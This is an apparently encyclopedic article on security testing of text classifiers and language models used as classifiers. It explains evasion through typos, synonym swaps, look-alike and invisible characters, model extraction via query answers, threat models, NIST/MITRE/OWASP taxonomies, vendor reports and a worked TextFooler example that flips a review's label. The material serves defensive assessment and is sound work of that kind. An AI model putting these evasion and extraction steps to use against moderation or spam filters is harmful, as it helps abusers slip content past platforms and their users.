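# Security assessment of machine learning text models: adversarial text, model extraction and testing without inside access

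## Text models in service and what an attacker can see

A security assessment of a text model tests whether an outsider can make a deployed machine learning model misclassify a text, or can copy the model by collecting its answers. These models filter spam, moderate posts, check claims and answer questions. They often decide whether an email or a comment reaches anyone, so some senders have good reason to fool them. Google (2023) reports that Gmail, YouTube and Google Play all use text classifiers to find phishing, abuse and scams, and that attackers respond with look-alike characters, invisible characters and blocks of added keywords. Google replaced the part of Gmail's spam filter that turns text into numbers with a version built to withstand such tricks. The filter's detection rate rose by 38% over the baseline, and its false positive rate (the share of legitimate mail it marks as spam)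 fell by 19.4%.

### The systems under test

The model under attack or assessment is the *target model*. In the simplest case it is a single classifier, which assigns each text one label from a fixed list. A spam filter has two labels. Toxicity classifiers similarly classify comments, but often return a number instead of a label. One of them, Perspective API, has served publishers and platforms for years, but its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as its last day, after which nobody can repeat a test against it.

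A language model can do the same job from written instructions. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes two models that label content under whatever policy the operator supplies. Each model takes the policy and the content together and returns a conclusion with its reasoning. OpenAI notes that a conventional classifier instead infers its decision boundary from many labelled examples. With these models, an operator can move the boundary by editing the policy. The weights are public, so an attacker can download the same model a platform runs, but may not have the platform's policy.

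Claim checking usually needs evidence, so a claim-checking pipeline first searches a document collection for relevant passages, then gives them and the claim to a model that decides whether the evidence supports the claim. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the general design retrieval-augmented generation. This design pairs a model with a separate retrieval system, whose contents the operator can change without retraining the model. If an assessor changes one word of a claim and the verdict flips, the fault may lie in the search or in the model that read the results.

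The remaining kind of target is a general language model behind an API, the interface through which a customer's program sends text and receives a reply. The model returns free text, but it acts as a classifier when asked a question with a fixed set of answers. Attacks written for ordinary classifiers then apply to it with little change. *LBA* (2026), for example, presents an attack that needs only labels and tests it on three large language models as well as on smaller networks.

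Operators also combine these parts. *RedHerring Attack* (2025) assumes a website where a classifier rejects some posts immediately, a second program checks the accepted posts for signs of an attack, and a human moderator reviews the posts it flags. A user may see only whether their post appears, and so cannot tell which part of the chain made the decision.

### Evasion and extraction in a spam filter

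A classifier is a function $f: X \to Y$ that maps each text in the set $X$ to a label in the list $Y$. Most classifiers first compute a score for each label, often a probability, and then return the label with the highest score or the one whose score passes a threshold.

*Evasion* means causing a wrong decision by changing the input while leaving the model untouched. Saxena (2020), in *TextDecepter*, writes the condition down for text. The attacker starts from a text $x$ that the model labels correctly and looks for a changed text $x'$ such that

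$$f(x') \neq f(x) \quad \text{and} \quad \mathrm{Sim}(x, x') \geq \epsilon,$$

where $\mathrm{Sim}$ measures similarity of meaning from 0 to 1 and $\epsilon$ is the lowest similarity the tester will accept. The second condition is a stand-in for something that no formula quite captures, namely that the correct answer must stay the same. A changed text that keeps its correct answer and gets a wrong decision is an *adversarial text*. The share of initially correct decisions that an attack turns wrong is its attack success rate, which a lenient similarity test can inflate.

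A spam filter simple enough to work through by hand comes from Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Each filter gives a message $x$ the score

$$s(x) = b + \sum_{i \in x} w_i$$

and blocks it when $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold $T$. Here $b$ is a constant and $w_i$ is the weight of feature $i$, usually a word. In one of the filters, naive Bayes, the weight is the logarithm of the word's frequency in spam divided by its frequency in legitimate mail, so words typical of legitimate mail have negative weights. The other, a maximum entropy filter, has the same form but sets its weights by fitting the labels directly.

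A spammer can evade either filter by appending words with negative weights, which bring the message's sum below the threshold and leave the sales pitch intact. Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights so that added words totalling −1 get half of all currently blocked spam through. On that scale, the most negative feature in the maximum entropy filter weighs −0.63, more than half of the total needed. The naive Bayes filter makes more errors on ordinary mail, but its most negative feature weighs only −0.13. Accuracy on ordinary mail is therefore a poor guide to how easily a filter can be evaded.

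*Model extraction* means using a model's answers to copy its behaviour or recover its parameters, which in this filter are the weights and the threshold. The measure of a behavioural copy is its fidelity, the rate at which it gives the same answer as the target, whether or not that answer is correct. On March 30, 2020, NIST published a vulnerability notice, CVE-2019-20634, about a real case involving the email security company Proofpoint. Proofpoint's product wrote spam scores into email headers. An attacker could collect these scores to train a copycat model, then learn from it how to write emails that score better.

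Proofpoint disputed how much this mattered. In its *Response to CVE-2019-20364* (2020) (the title swaps two digits), the company said that the score was an interim value that the product did not use directly for blocking. It also said that it updated its spam rules every five minutes and that the vast majority of its customers ran a second engine that adjusted its scoring for each recipient. It rated the flaw's severity as low, at 3.7. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, but in any pipeline, a good copy of one component predicts that component's score and does not by itself show whether an email will be delivered.

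Attackers often extract a model to help them evade it, since they can study a copy at leisure, but evasion does not require a copy. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, define the problem as finding the input the attacker most prefers among those the classifier accepts, such as the message with the fewest words changed from the ideal sales pitch. Solving that problem may take far less information than making a full copy.

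Two related attacks have different aims. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training process, typically by planting examples in the training data, to produce a faulty model. In an inference attack on training data, the attacker tries to discover what the data contained, such as whether it included a particular person's record.

### The threat model

A threat model for a text model in service states the attacker's goal, knowledge, feedback and query budget. A test result means little without all four, because an attack that fails under one threat model may succeed easily under another.

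If a spam filter has only two labels, any error on a spam message marks it "legitimate" and delivers it, which is what the spammer wants. With more labels, an attacker may want one particular wrong label or may accept any wrong label, and the second goal is easier to achieve.

An attacker's knowledge is what they have before sending the model any input. With *white-box access*, the attacker sees the model's weights and gradients. *Grey-box access* gives some internal information, such as the architecture without the weights. *Black-box access* gives only inputs and outputs. The attacker's own data also counts as knowledge. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and found none designed for an attacker with plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's training data. They consider this perhaps the most relevant case in practice.

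A little knowledge can make a spam filter much easier to evade. Lowd and Meek tried several ways of choosing words to add to spam without querying the filter. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because so many spammers already used them. The most common words in Reuters news articles worked, but it took about 1,350 of them to get the median blocked message past a naive Bayes filter. Choosing words that were common in Reuters articles but rare in a public spam archive reduced that number to 112.

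*Query budget* means the number of inputs that an attacker or assessor may send. According to Suya and colleagues, it is usually limited because the service caps the rate, queries cost money, or the attacker wants to avoid suspicion. How many queries are worth sending depends on what the attacker stands to gain. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test emails reasonable for getting 10 million messages through, but 10,000 may be too many if the filter guards only 1,000 accounts. Recent research on text assumes much tighter limits. *PivotAttack* (2026) compares label-only attacks at budgets from 50 to 500 queries, including on a fine-tuned version of the language model Qwen2.5. In *LBA*'s experiments, the attack kept improving as the budget grew, so a test limited to 100 queries does not show that a model would resist an attack with a larger budget.

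### The ladder of feedback

The feedback an attacker receives after each query determines how they can search. White-box access provides the most informative feedback, gradients, which show how the score would respond to a small change in each part of the input. In the spam filter, the gradients are the weights, so the attacker can sort the word list by weight and take the words with the most negative weights, without making any queries.

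The next level down is *score access*, where the model returns a probability or confidence for each label. The attacker changes one word at a time and keeps each change that lowers the spam score. This is very effective against the linear filter. If the filter returns $s(x)$ itself, adding a single word and subtracting the old score from the new one gives that word's weight exactly, so finding the weights of $n$ words takes $n + 1$ queries. Many services return scores for only the few likeliest labels, which gives the attacker less information. Saxena notes that the language APIs of Google, Amazon and Microsoft return confidence scores, while a social media platform that screens for toxic posts does not show them to the person posting. Operators can also reveal scores by accident. With Proofpoint, mail to a non-existent address could bounce back with the score in its header.

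With *label-only access*, the model returns only its decision. Most single-word changes then have no visible effect, so the attacker cannot tell a useless word from one that helps but not enough to change the label. Lowd and Meek address this by testing words on a message close to the decision threshold. Starting from a legitimate message, the attacker removes and adds words one at a time, moving towards a spam message, until the label flips. The last two messages differ by one word, so both usually lie close to the threshold. The attacker then adds each candidate word to the one labelled spam. If the label changes to legitimate, the word is a good one. A longer version also compares good words with one another to find the strongest.

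At the lowest level of access, the attacker gets no feedback before the real attempt. They can only make educated guesses, as with the Reuters words, or build the adversarial text on a *surrogate model*, a local stand-in for the target, and hope for *transfer*, meaning that text that fools the surrogate also fools the target.

The table gives Lowd and Meek's results for attackers with the lower levels of access. It shows how many added words get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of queries needed to find those words in brackets.

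| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| Label only, first good words found | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Label only, strongest words | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

These filters date from 2004 and are far simpler than a current language model, so the absolute numbers do not carry over. Retraining can also make results out of date, so an assessment describes the model only as it was during the test. Using up to 100 words from a list of the strongest, the attack cut blocked spam by 87% for the naive Bayes filter and by more than 99% for the maximum entropy filter. After Lowd and Meek retrained the filters on data that included attacked messages, the loss almost disappeared.

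Existing attacks do not always make good use of additional feedback from a service. Suya and colleagues adapted a strong image attack to the case where the service returns only the top label's score. Their version beat the previous best attack for that setting but did worse than an attack that used only labels. An assessor with access to scores should therefore also run label-only attacks before concluding that a model resists attack.

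### Why text differs from images

Much of the theory of evasion was developed for images, where an attacker can change every pixel by an amount too small to see. Limiting the size of the change almost guarantees that the picture still shows the same thing. Text doesn't allow such small changes, because no word lies one per cent of the way from "invoice" to "refund", and following a promising gradient usually doesn't lead to an actual word.

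A small edit can greatly change a text's meaning. Replacing "bad" with "good" in a film review can reverse its verdict, and a classifier that then changes its label is right to do so. Text attacks therefore have to meet conditions that image attacks can skip. Saxena asks that the new text keep its meaning, stay grammatical and read naturally. The nearest equivalent to an invisible pixel change is the use of invisible or look-alike characters, which leave the text looking the same to a reader but give the model different character codes.

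Discrete features also make extraction harder, at least in theory. Lowd and Meek proved that when a linear classifier has continuous features, an attacker who sees only the labels can recover every weight to any chosen precision in a reasonable (polynomial) number of queries, by changing one feature gradually until the label flips. An attacker can't make gradual changes to yes-or-no features, such as whether a word is present. Even deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the label is then NP-complete, which means that no known method solves the hardest cases efficiently. Hard-to-recover weights still give an operator little protection against evasion. If every word change counts equally, Lowd and Meek's algorithm finds an accepted message with at most twice the minimum number of changes, again in polynomially many queries.

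### Assessment and verification

An assessment searches for failures. One adversarial text proves that the model can fail, but if the search finds none, a better search might still find one. Verification proves that no failure exists within stated limits. *Security and Privacy*, a textbook chapter on machine learning in software, illustrates such a claim with an image that a model would still label as violent after any possible change to 5% of its pixels.

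For the spam filter, anyone who has the weights can verify a claim of this kind with simple arithmetic. They start with a blocked message's score and add the $k$ most negative weights among the words the message lacks. If the total still exceeds the threshold, adding up to $k$ words will not get that message through. The proof applies only to that message and to added words, so it doesn't cover other changes, such as misspelling the product's name.

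Neural networks are much harder to verify. Vassilev and colleagues describe formal methods that can certify small networks, but these require heavy computation and support only some kinds of internal operation. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, find that exact methods offer formal certificates that heuristic search cannot, but that scale remains the main obstacle. Randomized smoothing, which takes the most likely prediction under random noise, works on larger models, but its standard guarantee covers small continuous changes, not word replacements.

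Without the weights, an assessor could in principle verify a claim about word replacements by trying every permitted version of a text, since their number is finite. But even a 20-word message with ten acceptable substitutes for each word has 1,159,201 versions if the attacker may replace up to three words. With a limit of 1,000 queries, the assessor could test fewer than one in a thousand of them.

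## Which attacks security assessors test

An assessor can't try every version of a text, so they have to choose which attacks to run. Researchers have published far more attacks than anyone runs against a client's model. Vassilev and colleagues count more than 11,000 papers on attacks and defences published between 2021 and July 2024. Practical guides cover far fewer attacks. *AI security testing*, a guide from the nonprofit software security foundation OWASP, names three key threats to models that classify or predict: evasion, model extraction (which OWASP calls model exfiltration) and poisoning. Poisoning targets the training process, so an assessor who can only query the finished model is left with evasion and extraction.

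Consultancies also spend much of their time on ordinary software flaws. Anley's *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, which describes the work of the security company NCC Group, covers passwords left in code, vulnerable web applications and model files that run malicious code when loaded. An attacker who breaks in through one of these flaws may be able to take the weights directly, without querying the model. Anley calls the black-box perspective typical of security assessments. NCC Group reproduced published results on evasion, poisoning and two attacks on training data, but not on model extraction, although Anley considers it viable in practice.

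### How the taxonomies classify evasion and extraction

NIST sorts attacks by the property they damage. Evasion violates integrity, because it makes the model give wrong answers. Extraction counts as a privacy compromise, even if it reveals nothing about any person. Vassilev and colleagues explain that extraction would fall under confidentiality in traditional security taxonomies, but that researchers in this field use "privacy" for secrets about the model as well as for personal data.

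*ATLAS* (2020), a catalogue of attacks that the US nonprofit MITRE still updates, sorts them by the attacker's goal at each stage of an operation. Its entry *Evade AI Model* covers data crafted to stop a model from correctly identifying what the data contains. PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of the catalogue, lists this technique under the goals of gaining initial access, avoiding detection and causing harm. Another entry, *Exfiltration via AI Inference API*, groups model extraction with attacks that leak training data.

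MITRE has two entries for training a copy of a model on that model's answers. *Extract AI Model* applies when the attacker wants the copy itself, for example to avoid paying for each query. *Train Proxy via Replication* applies when the attacker wants the copy only to prepare another attack, such as evasion.

OWASP's *Input threats* groups evasion and extraction because both work through inputs to a deployed system. OWASP's *AI Testing Guide*, still an incubator project, separates them. The security site HackerNoobTips lists the guide's tests, with evasion as a test of the model and extraction as a test of the application.

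| Taxonomy or guide | Evasion | Extraction |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, by Vassilev and colleagues | Integrity violation, NISTAML.022 (black-box: NISTAML.025) | Privacy compromise, NISTAML.031 |
| ATLAS, by MITRE | AML.T0015 | AML.T0024.002, or AML.T0005.001 for a copy that serves another attack |
| *Input threats*, by OWASP | Input threat | Input threat |
| *AI Testing Guide*, as listed by HackerNoobTips | Model test, AITG-MOD-01 | Application test, AITG-APP-09 |

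Vendors do not always use these codes in the same way. Dreadnode's *Traditional ML Red Teaming*, the documentation of a commercial testing service, tags extraction findings with AML.T0040, MITRE's code for access to a model through its API. It tags evasion findings with AML.T0043 and AML.T0049, not AML.T0015. A client who compares two vendors' reports by code alone could conclude that the vendors ran different attacks when they ran the same one.

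Assessors can also miss attacks on a language model used as a classifier, because threat lists separate predictive models from generative ones. OWASP lists evasion as a key threat for predictive models and prompt injection, in which a text contains instructions meant to hijack the model, as a key threat for generative models. NIST's index likewise lists evasion only under predictive AI, although Vassilev and colleagues note that generative models also perform predictive tasks. An assessor who uses only the generative list might test whether a comment can hijack a moderation model, but not whether a misspelling changes the model's decision.

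### Evidence from industry

There is little evidence on how companies prepare for these attacks. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations, before most companies used large language models, and 25 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024) and found that the attacks researchers study apply to systems in use, but that researchers often assume the attacker has information that real attackers rarely have.

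In *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues argue that research concentrates on sophisticated optimisation while real attackers make do with simpler methods. Vassilev and colleagues summarise one example from the paper, a commercial phishing detector that examines images of web pages and passes uncertain cases to human analysts. Among 4,600 uncertain cases, Apruzzese and colleagues identified 100 adversarial ones, about 2%. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring.

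This case shows that attackers use crude methods against a commercial product. The equivalents for text are the look-alike characters and added keywords that Google reports in spam. An assessor who runs only optimised word substitutions would miss them. The case can't show how often evasion succeeds, because a page that fooled the detector completely would not have counted as uncertain and so would not have reached the analysts. The more sophisticated attacks might be among those missing pages.

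MITRE grades each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realized, where realized means that real attackers have used it. PromptRiskDB's copy of MITRE's catalogue lists both evasion and extraction as realized. These grades cover all kinds of model, including the large language models targeted by distillation campaigns, so they don't show that criminals have copied a spam filter. Vassilev and colleagues describe several of the catalogue's attacks on security products, including the one on Proofpoint, as demonstrations by researchers that did not lead to attacks in the wild.

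Some of the catalogue's cases also start with far more access than an outsider has. In one exercise that PromptRiskDB reproduces, Microsoft's own attack team used the target model and its data to craft adversarial inputs offline. The team then checked them through an exposed API and replayed them against the production system. The exercise shows that such inputs can work in production, but not that someone without the model could have found them.

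### An engagement from scope to retest

OWASP divides an AI security test into eight steps: set the scope, understand the system, identify threats, design attacks, run them, assess the risks, plan the fixes and retest. Most of its detailed advice concerns prompt injection and systems built on language models, but much of it also applies to classifiers, such as a filter that rejects abusive comments.

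The company and the assessor first agree on what the test should find out, such as whether a user can get an abusive comment published without changing its meaning, or whether a competitor can copy the filter. They also agree on which interface the assessor may query, how many times and how fast. If the company lifts its usual rate limits for the test, the assessor should say so in the report, because a real attacker would still face them. The agreement should also cover what happens to any copy of the model the assessor makes. Dreadnode, for instance, can save an extracted model to its own platform, where it stays private until the client publishes it.

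The number of permitted queries limits which attacks an assessor can test. Evasion needs queries for each text, while extraction uses them to build one training set. Dreadnode warns that attacks which rank words by importance need at least as many queries as the text has tokens (words or pieces of words). A 150-token comment may therefore take 150 queries before the search for replacements begins. With 20,000 queries in total and a limit of 200 per comment, the assessor can attack 100 comments but has no queries left for extraction.

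The assessor matches the attacks to the feedback that a real user gets. If users see only whether their comment appears, the main test should use only the model's labels. A second test that also uses the model's scores can show how much more effective attacks would be if the scores leaked. The assessor should also try edits that a person could make by hand, such as spacing out the letters of an insult.

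To run the test, the assessor first sends the filter the unchanged comments and excludes any it gets wrong from the attack success rate. OWASP recommends a similar check before testing AI agents, because a control that never worked can be mistaken for one that an attack has broken.

For prompt injection, OWASP advises testers to send attacks through the system's API instead of directly to the model, so that the production filters apply. It also advises using the production model version and configuration, and repeating the test if the answers vary. Testing the full system shows what a user could achieve, but the assessor may still need to test the parts separately to find the fault. For systems that retrieve documents, such as a claim checker, OWASP recommends confirming that the search retrieves a planted document before testing how the model responds to it.

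In its advice on agents, OWASP asks testers to report the steps needed to reproduce each finding, the share of attempts that succeeded, and the threats they did not test. It treats gaps in coverage as findings. After the company has fixed the problems, the assessor tests again.

OWASP gives little weight to how much effort a successful attack took, because widely available tools can vary an input automatically. That makes sense where a single success does serious harm, but effort matters more for a spam filter, since a spammer who needs thousands of queries for each message may lose money. The report should therefore include the number of queries per successful attack.

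### What the tools automate

OWASP's guide for predictive models covers four open-source tools: the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), Armory, Foolbox and TextAttack. TextAttack is the one designed specifically for text, and it builds published attacks from four interchangeable parts. ART works with many kinds of data and includes extraction attacks. The four do not include Counterfit, Microsoft's command-line tool for running attacks from other libraries.

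A tool on such a list may no longer be maintained. Before relying on it, an assessor should check its recent releases and try it on a small model with a known weakness. A broken attack finds nothing, so its output can look the same as that of a working attack on a robust model.

Dreadnode runs its own implementations of published attacks and does not need TextAttack. ART is optional and used only for extraction. The service offers six evasion attacks for text. DeepWordBug introduces typos into important words, TextFooler replaces words in order of their importance, and TextBugger combines the two approaches. For extraction, the client supplies a pool of inputs, and the software collects the target's answers, trains a surrogate model on them and measures how closely the surrogate matches the target on held-out inputs.

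The software counts the queries and reports whether the label changed, how much the text differs from the original and which words differ. A person still has to decide whether the meaning stayed the same. Dreadnode also records the first 20 steps of each attack, but only every tenth step after that, so an assessor who needs a complete record of queries has to keep one separately.

The choice of attacks limits what an assessor can conclude from a clean result. Dreadnode's catalogue marks two attacks on numeric data as decision-based, meaning they need only the model's label, but it marks none of its text attacks this way. An assessor testing a comment filter that shows no scores should therefore check whether a tool's text attacks can work from labels alone.

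### A sample report on a text classifier

AIShield's *Vulnerability Analysis* (2024) is a six-page sample report from a testing service owned by Bosch. It covers an extraction attack on a text classifier, with grey-box access and 20,000 queries. The first page shows a critical alert and a recommendation to install defences. The report lists the stolen model's "relative accuracy" as 73.0% on that page and 74% on the next.

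By AIShield's definition, relative accuracy is the same thing as fidelity. A table further down gives the models' accuracy against the correct answers on 1,400 samples:

| Model | Accuracy | F1 score | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.0% | 0.96 | 53.08 ms |
| Extracted copy | 73.0% | 0.73 | 65.31 ms |

The 73.0% on the first page is identical to the copy's accuracy in this table. AIShield may have printed accuracy where it meant fidelity, though the difference could also come from rounding or from two separate runs. The table can't settle the matter. Assume that both models classified the same samples. The original is wrong on only 4% of them, so at most 4 percentage points of the copy's correct answers can fall where the original is wrong. Both models are then right on at least 69% of the samples. They agree most often if the original is right wherever the copy is,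 and if both give the same wrong answer on the remaining 4%, which makes 77%. Fidelity must lie between those limits:

$$0.73 + 0.96 - 1 = 0.69 \;\leq\; \text{fidelity} \;\leq\; 0.77 = 0.73 + 0.04$$

Both published figures fit, and the gap of one percentage point matters little for the risk, because the usual 95% margin of error for a random sample of 1,400 texts would be about 2.3 points either way. It matters more that a client can't tell which quantity the headline refers to.

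How serious a 74% match is depends on the task, which AIShield does not name. If the original model gave the same label 74% of the time, a program that always returned that label would match it equally well without sending any queries. A classifier trained on public data would be a fairer baseline, since an attacker could build one without using the service. The report's appendix includes a confusion matrix, a table that counts predictions for each true label. A client could use it to judge how unevenly the labels are distributed, but would have to work out the baseline themselves.

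Dreadnode's threshold for a useful copy has a similar weakness. The service offers to save a stolen model once its fidelity reaches 0.5. With two labels, random guessing would reach that level on average.

AIShield's copy is also a poor replacement for the service, with an error rate of 27% compared with the original's 4%. An attacker might still use the copy to write adversarial texts, but AIShield reports no test of whether texts that fool the copy also fool the original. A client would have learned much more about the practical danger from such a test than from AIShield's comparison of running times, which doesn't name the hardware.

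Two further omissions make the attack hard to repeat. AIShield calls its access grey-box but does not say what inside information it had, so the result doesn't carry over to an attacker with none. It also lists many extraction methods, including its own proprietary ones, but does not say which one produced this copy. Unlike Dreadnode's findings, AIShield's do not include a curve showing how fidelity grew with the number of queries. A client could use such a curve to judge whether a limit of 2,000 queries would have stopped the attack or only slightly reduced the copy's quality.

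AIShield links the result to two entries in OWASP's machine learning top ten, model stealing and model inversion. However, it describes model inversion as modifying inputs so that a system fails to recognise them, which is evasion, and the report contains no evasion test. A client who reads only the report's list of standards could believe that the assessment covered both entries.

### What EU law requires

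No general rule requires an operator to commission a test like AIShield's. NIST's taxonomy is voluntary, and OWASP's guides have no legal force. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring one, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. One group of these systems covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment. A text model that filters job applications would normally belong to this group, but an ordinary spam filter would not. The other group is AI in products covered by the EU product safety laws listed in Annex I.

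According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must be resilient against unauthorised attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, including adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the model err, and confidentiality attacks, which the article does not define. Model extraction is a confidentiality attack as Vassilev and colleagues explain the term, because it exposes information about the model that the operator wants to keep secret.

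Article 15 sets no maximum attack success rate, minimum query budget or test method. It leaves measurement to benchmarks, and the Commission is to encourage their development. Providers must state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but accuracy on ordinary texts is weak evidence of how well a system resists evasion, as Lowd and Meek's tests of spam filters showed.

Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act covers errors and inconsistencies in one paragraph and attempts at manipulation in another. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) similarly distinguishes adversarial changes to a model's inputs from natural ones, such as a shift in the kind of data it receives. A provider who shows that a model copes well with new slang, which is a natural change, has not yet shown that it withstands someone trying to fool it.

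None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the starting date at December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2, 2028 for Annex I systems. The EU attributes the change partly to delays in the technical standards that providers need in order to comply. Systems on the market before the relevant date fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such a change.

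## Finding an adversarial text when the model returns scores

A score shows an attacker whether an edit helped even when the label stays the same, so they can work towards a wrong decision in small steps. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that builds such attacks from four parts: a goal function that defines success, a transformation that produces candidate edits, constraints that reject edits that change the text too much, and a search method that determines which edits to try and in what order.

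Morris and colleagues sorted 16 published attacks by these parts and found that new attacks often have only one or two new parts and borrow the rest. Most attacks on classifiers aim for any wrong label and differ mainly in their edits and search methods. In TextAttack, all 16 leave stop words, such as "the" and "and", unchanged.

### The permitted edits

The simplest edit is a misspelling. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues introduced an attack called DeepWordBug in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (2018). It swaps two adjacent letters in a word or replaces, deletes or inserts one, so "artist" becomes "artsit", "arxist", "artst" or "articst". Many models of the time had a fixed dictionary and represented every word outside it as the same "unknown" word, so a typo kept the model from identifying a word that a reader could still recognize.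 A typo rarely produces another real word, because there are about 8 billion possible strings of seven letters and a model's dictionary often held no more than 50,000 words.

BERT, the Google language model that many of these attacks target, splits rare words into pieces, so a misspelled word reaches it as an unusual series of fragments. Models that read individual characters can fail too. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) changed "local" to "loral" and found that their model represented the misspelling much like "moral" and "coral".

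*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) uses five edits. It can put a space inside a word, delete a letter, swap two letters, replace a character with one that looks similar or is next to it on the keyboard, or replace the whole word with one of similar meaning. "Foolish" may become "folish", "fooilsh", "fo0lish" or "silly". DeepWordBug makes its typos at random, but TextBugger tries all five edits and keeps the one that lowers the correct label's score most, so it usually has to change fewer words.

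Misspellings can also damage the part of a message the attacker needs. *ReinforceBug* (2021), which presents a rival attack, found that TextBugger altered 9% of the web links in a set of emails and 98% of those in a set of tweets. A spam message with a broken link is useless to the spammer, so counting it as a successful attack overstates the threat.

A reader can notice the zero in "fo0lish", but not the look-alike and invisible characters that Google reports finding in spam. The Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" look the same in most fonts, and an invisible zero-width space can split "refund" in two for the model. An operator can counter both tricks by converting look-alikes to standard letters and removing invisible characters before the text reaches the model, so a test should include this step.

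Replacing whole words avoids visible errors. The attacker can take synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, or from word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words used in similar contexts close together. Ordinary word vectors place "worst" and "better" close together because they appear in similar contexts, but swapping them reverses the meaning of a review. Several attacks therefore use "counter-fitted" vectors, which are adjusted so that a word's nearest neighbours are more likely to be synonyms.

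Names need separate treatment. PWWS (probability weighted word saliency), a 2019 attack, takes synonyms from WordNet and, according to *Semantic Stealth* (2024), replaces names with other names of the same type. Swapping one actor for another may not affect the verdict of a film review, but in claim checking it changes the claim and possibly the correct answer. *Generating Valid and Natural Adversarial Examples with Large Language Models* (2023) does not replace names or pronouns, and gets its synonyms from a large language model.

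Synonym lists also ignore the sentence around the word. In an example from Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), *BAE*, a list might offer "broke" for "poor" in "The restaurant service was poor". Their attack, BAE, hides a word and collects the likeliest replacements from BERT, a masked language model (one trained to fill in hidden words). These usually fit the grammar but may reverse the meaning, such as "bad" for "good" in "the food was good". BAE rejects a replacement if it is a different part of speech or if an automatic measure of similarity between the new text and the original falls below 0.8. It can also insert a word next to an existing one, which keeps all the original words.

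*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) leaves the word being replaced visible while BERT generates candidates. BERT's suggestions then tend to stay closer to the original meaning, whereas if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. A single pass through BERT also supplies candidates for every position in the text, while hiding words takes a separate pass for each one. The attacker makes these passes on their own copy of BERT, so they don't count as queries to the target. BERT still doesn't distinguish synonyms from antonyms, so for sentiment tasks Li, Ma and colleagues use a dictionary to remove antonyms.

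### TextFooler step by step

TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), first finds the words that matter most to the model's decision, then replaces them one at a time. Let $F_y(X)$ be the score that the target model gives the correct label $y$ for the text $X$, and let $X_{\setminus w}$ be the text without the word $w$. The importance of the word is the fall in that score when the attacker deletes it:

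$$I(w) = F_y(X) - F_y(X_{\setminus w})$$

If the deletion alone changes the model's decision to another label $y'$, TextFooler adds the rise in that label's score:

$$I(w) = \big(F_y(X) - F_y(X_{\setminus w})\big) + \big(F_{y'}(X_{\setminus w}) - F_{y'}(X)\big)$$

With two labels whose scores add up to 1, this doubles the word's importance.

TextFooler removes stop words from the ranking and starts with the most important remaining word. It finds up to 50 neighbours among the counter-fitted vectors, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. It keeps only those that are the same part of speech and leave the whole text similar enough to the original, then queries the target with each one substituted for the word. If any candidates change the label, TextFooler picks the one of those that keeps the text most similar to the original, and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct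 label's score most, if any does, and moves on to the next word.

As an invented example, take a 20-word film review: "The acting felt wooden and the dull plot dragged on for two hours, so we left before the boring end." The model correctly labels it negative with a score of 0.96. The attacker wants the label "positive", which requires a negative score below 0.5. Deleting each word in turn gives these results:

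| Deleted word | Negative score without it | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| dull | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| boring | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| wooden | 0.87 | 0.09 |
| dragged | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| left | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| each of the other 15 | 0.95 to 0.97 | −0.01 to 0.01 |

The attacker starts with "dull". The part-of-speech check removes "dullness", and the sentence check removes "blunt" because it is an odd way to describe a plot. Among the remaining candidates, "drab" lowers the score to 0.88 and "dreary" to 0.83. Neither changes the label, so the attacker keeps "dreary" and moves on to "boring".

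| Step | Negative score afterwards | Most queries used so far |
|---|---|---|
| Query the original review | 0.96 | 1 |
| Delete each word in turn, then restore it | 0.96 | 21 |
| dull → dreary | 0.83 | 71 |
| boring → tedious | 0.71 | 121 |
| wooden → stiff | 0.58 | 171 |
| dragged → plodded | 0.44 | 221 |

In the last step, "crawled" would also have changed the label, with an even lower score of 0.39, but TextFooler selects "plodded" because its text similarity is higher (0.93 versus 0.88). The review now reads: "The acting felt stiff and the dreary plot plodded on for two hours, so we left before the tedious end." A reader would still call it negative, but the model labels it positive.

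For a text of $n$ words, with up to $k$ candidates for each of the $m$ words tried, the attack needs at most

$$1 + n + mk$$

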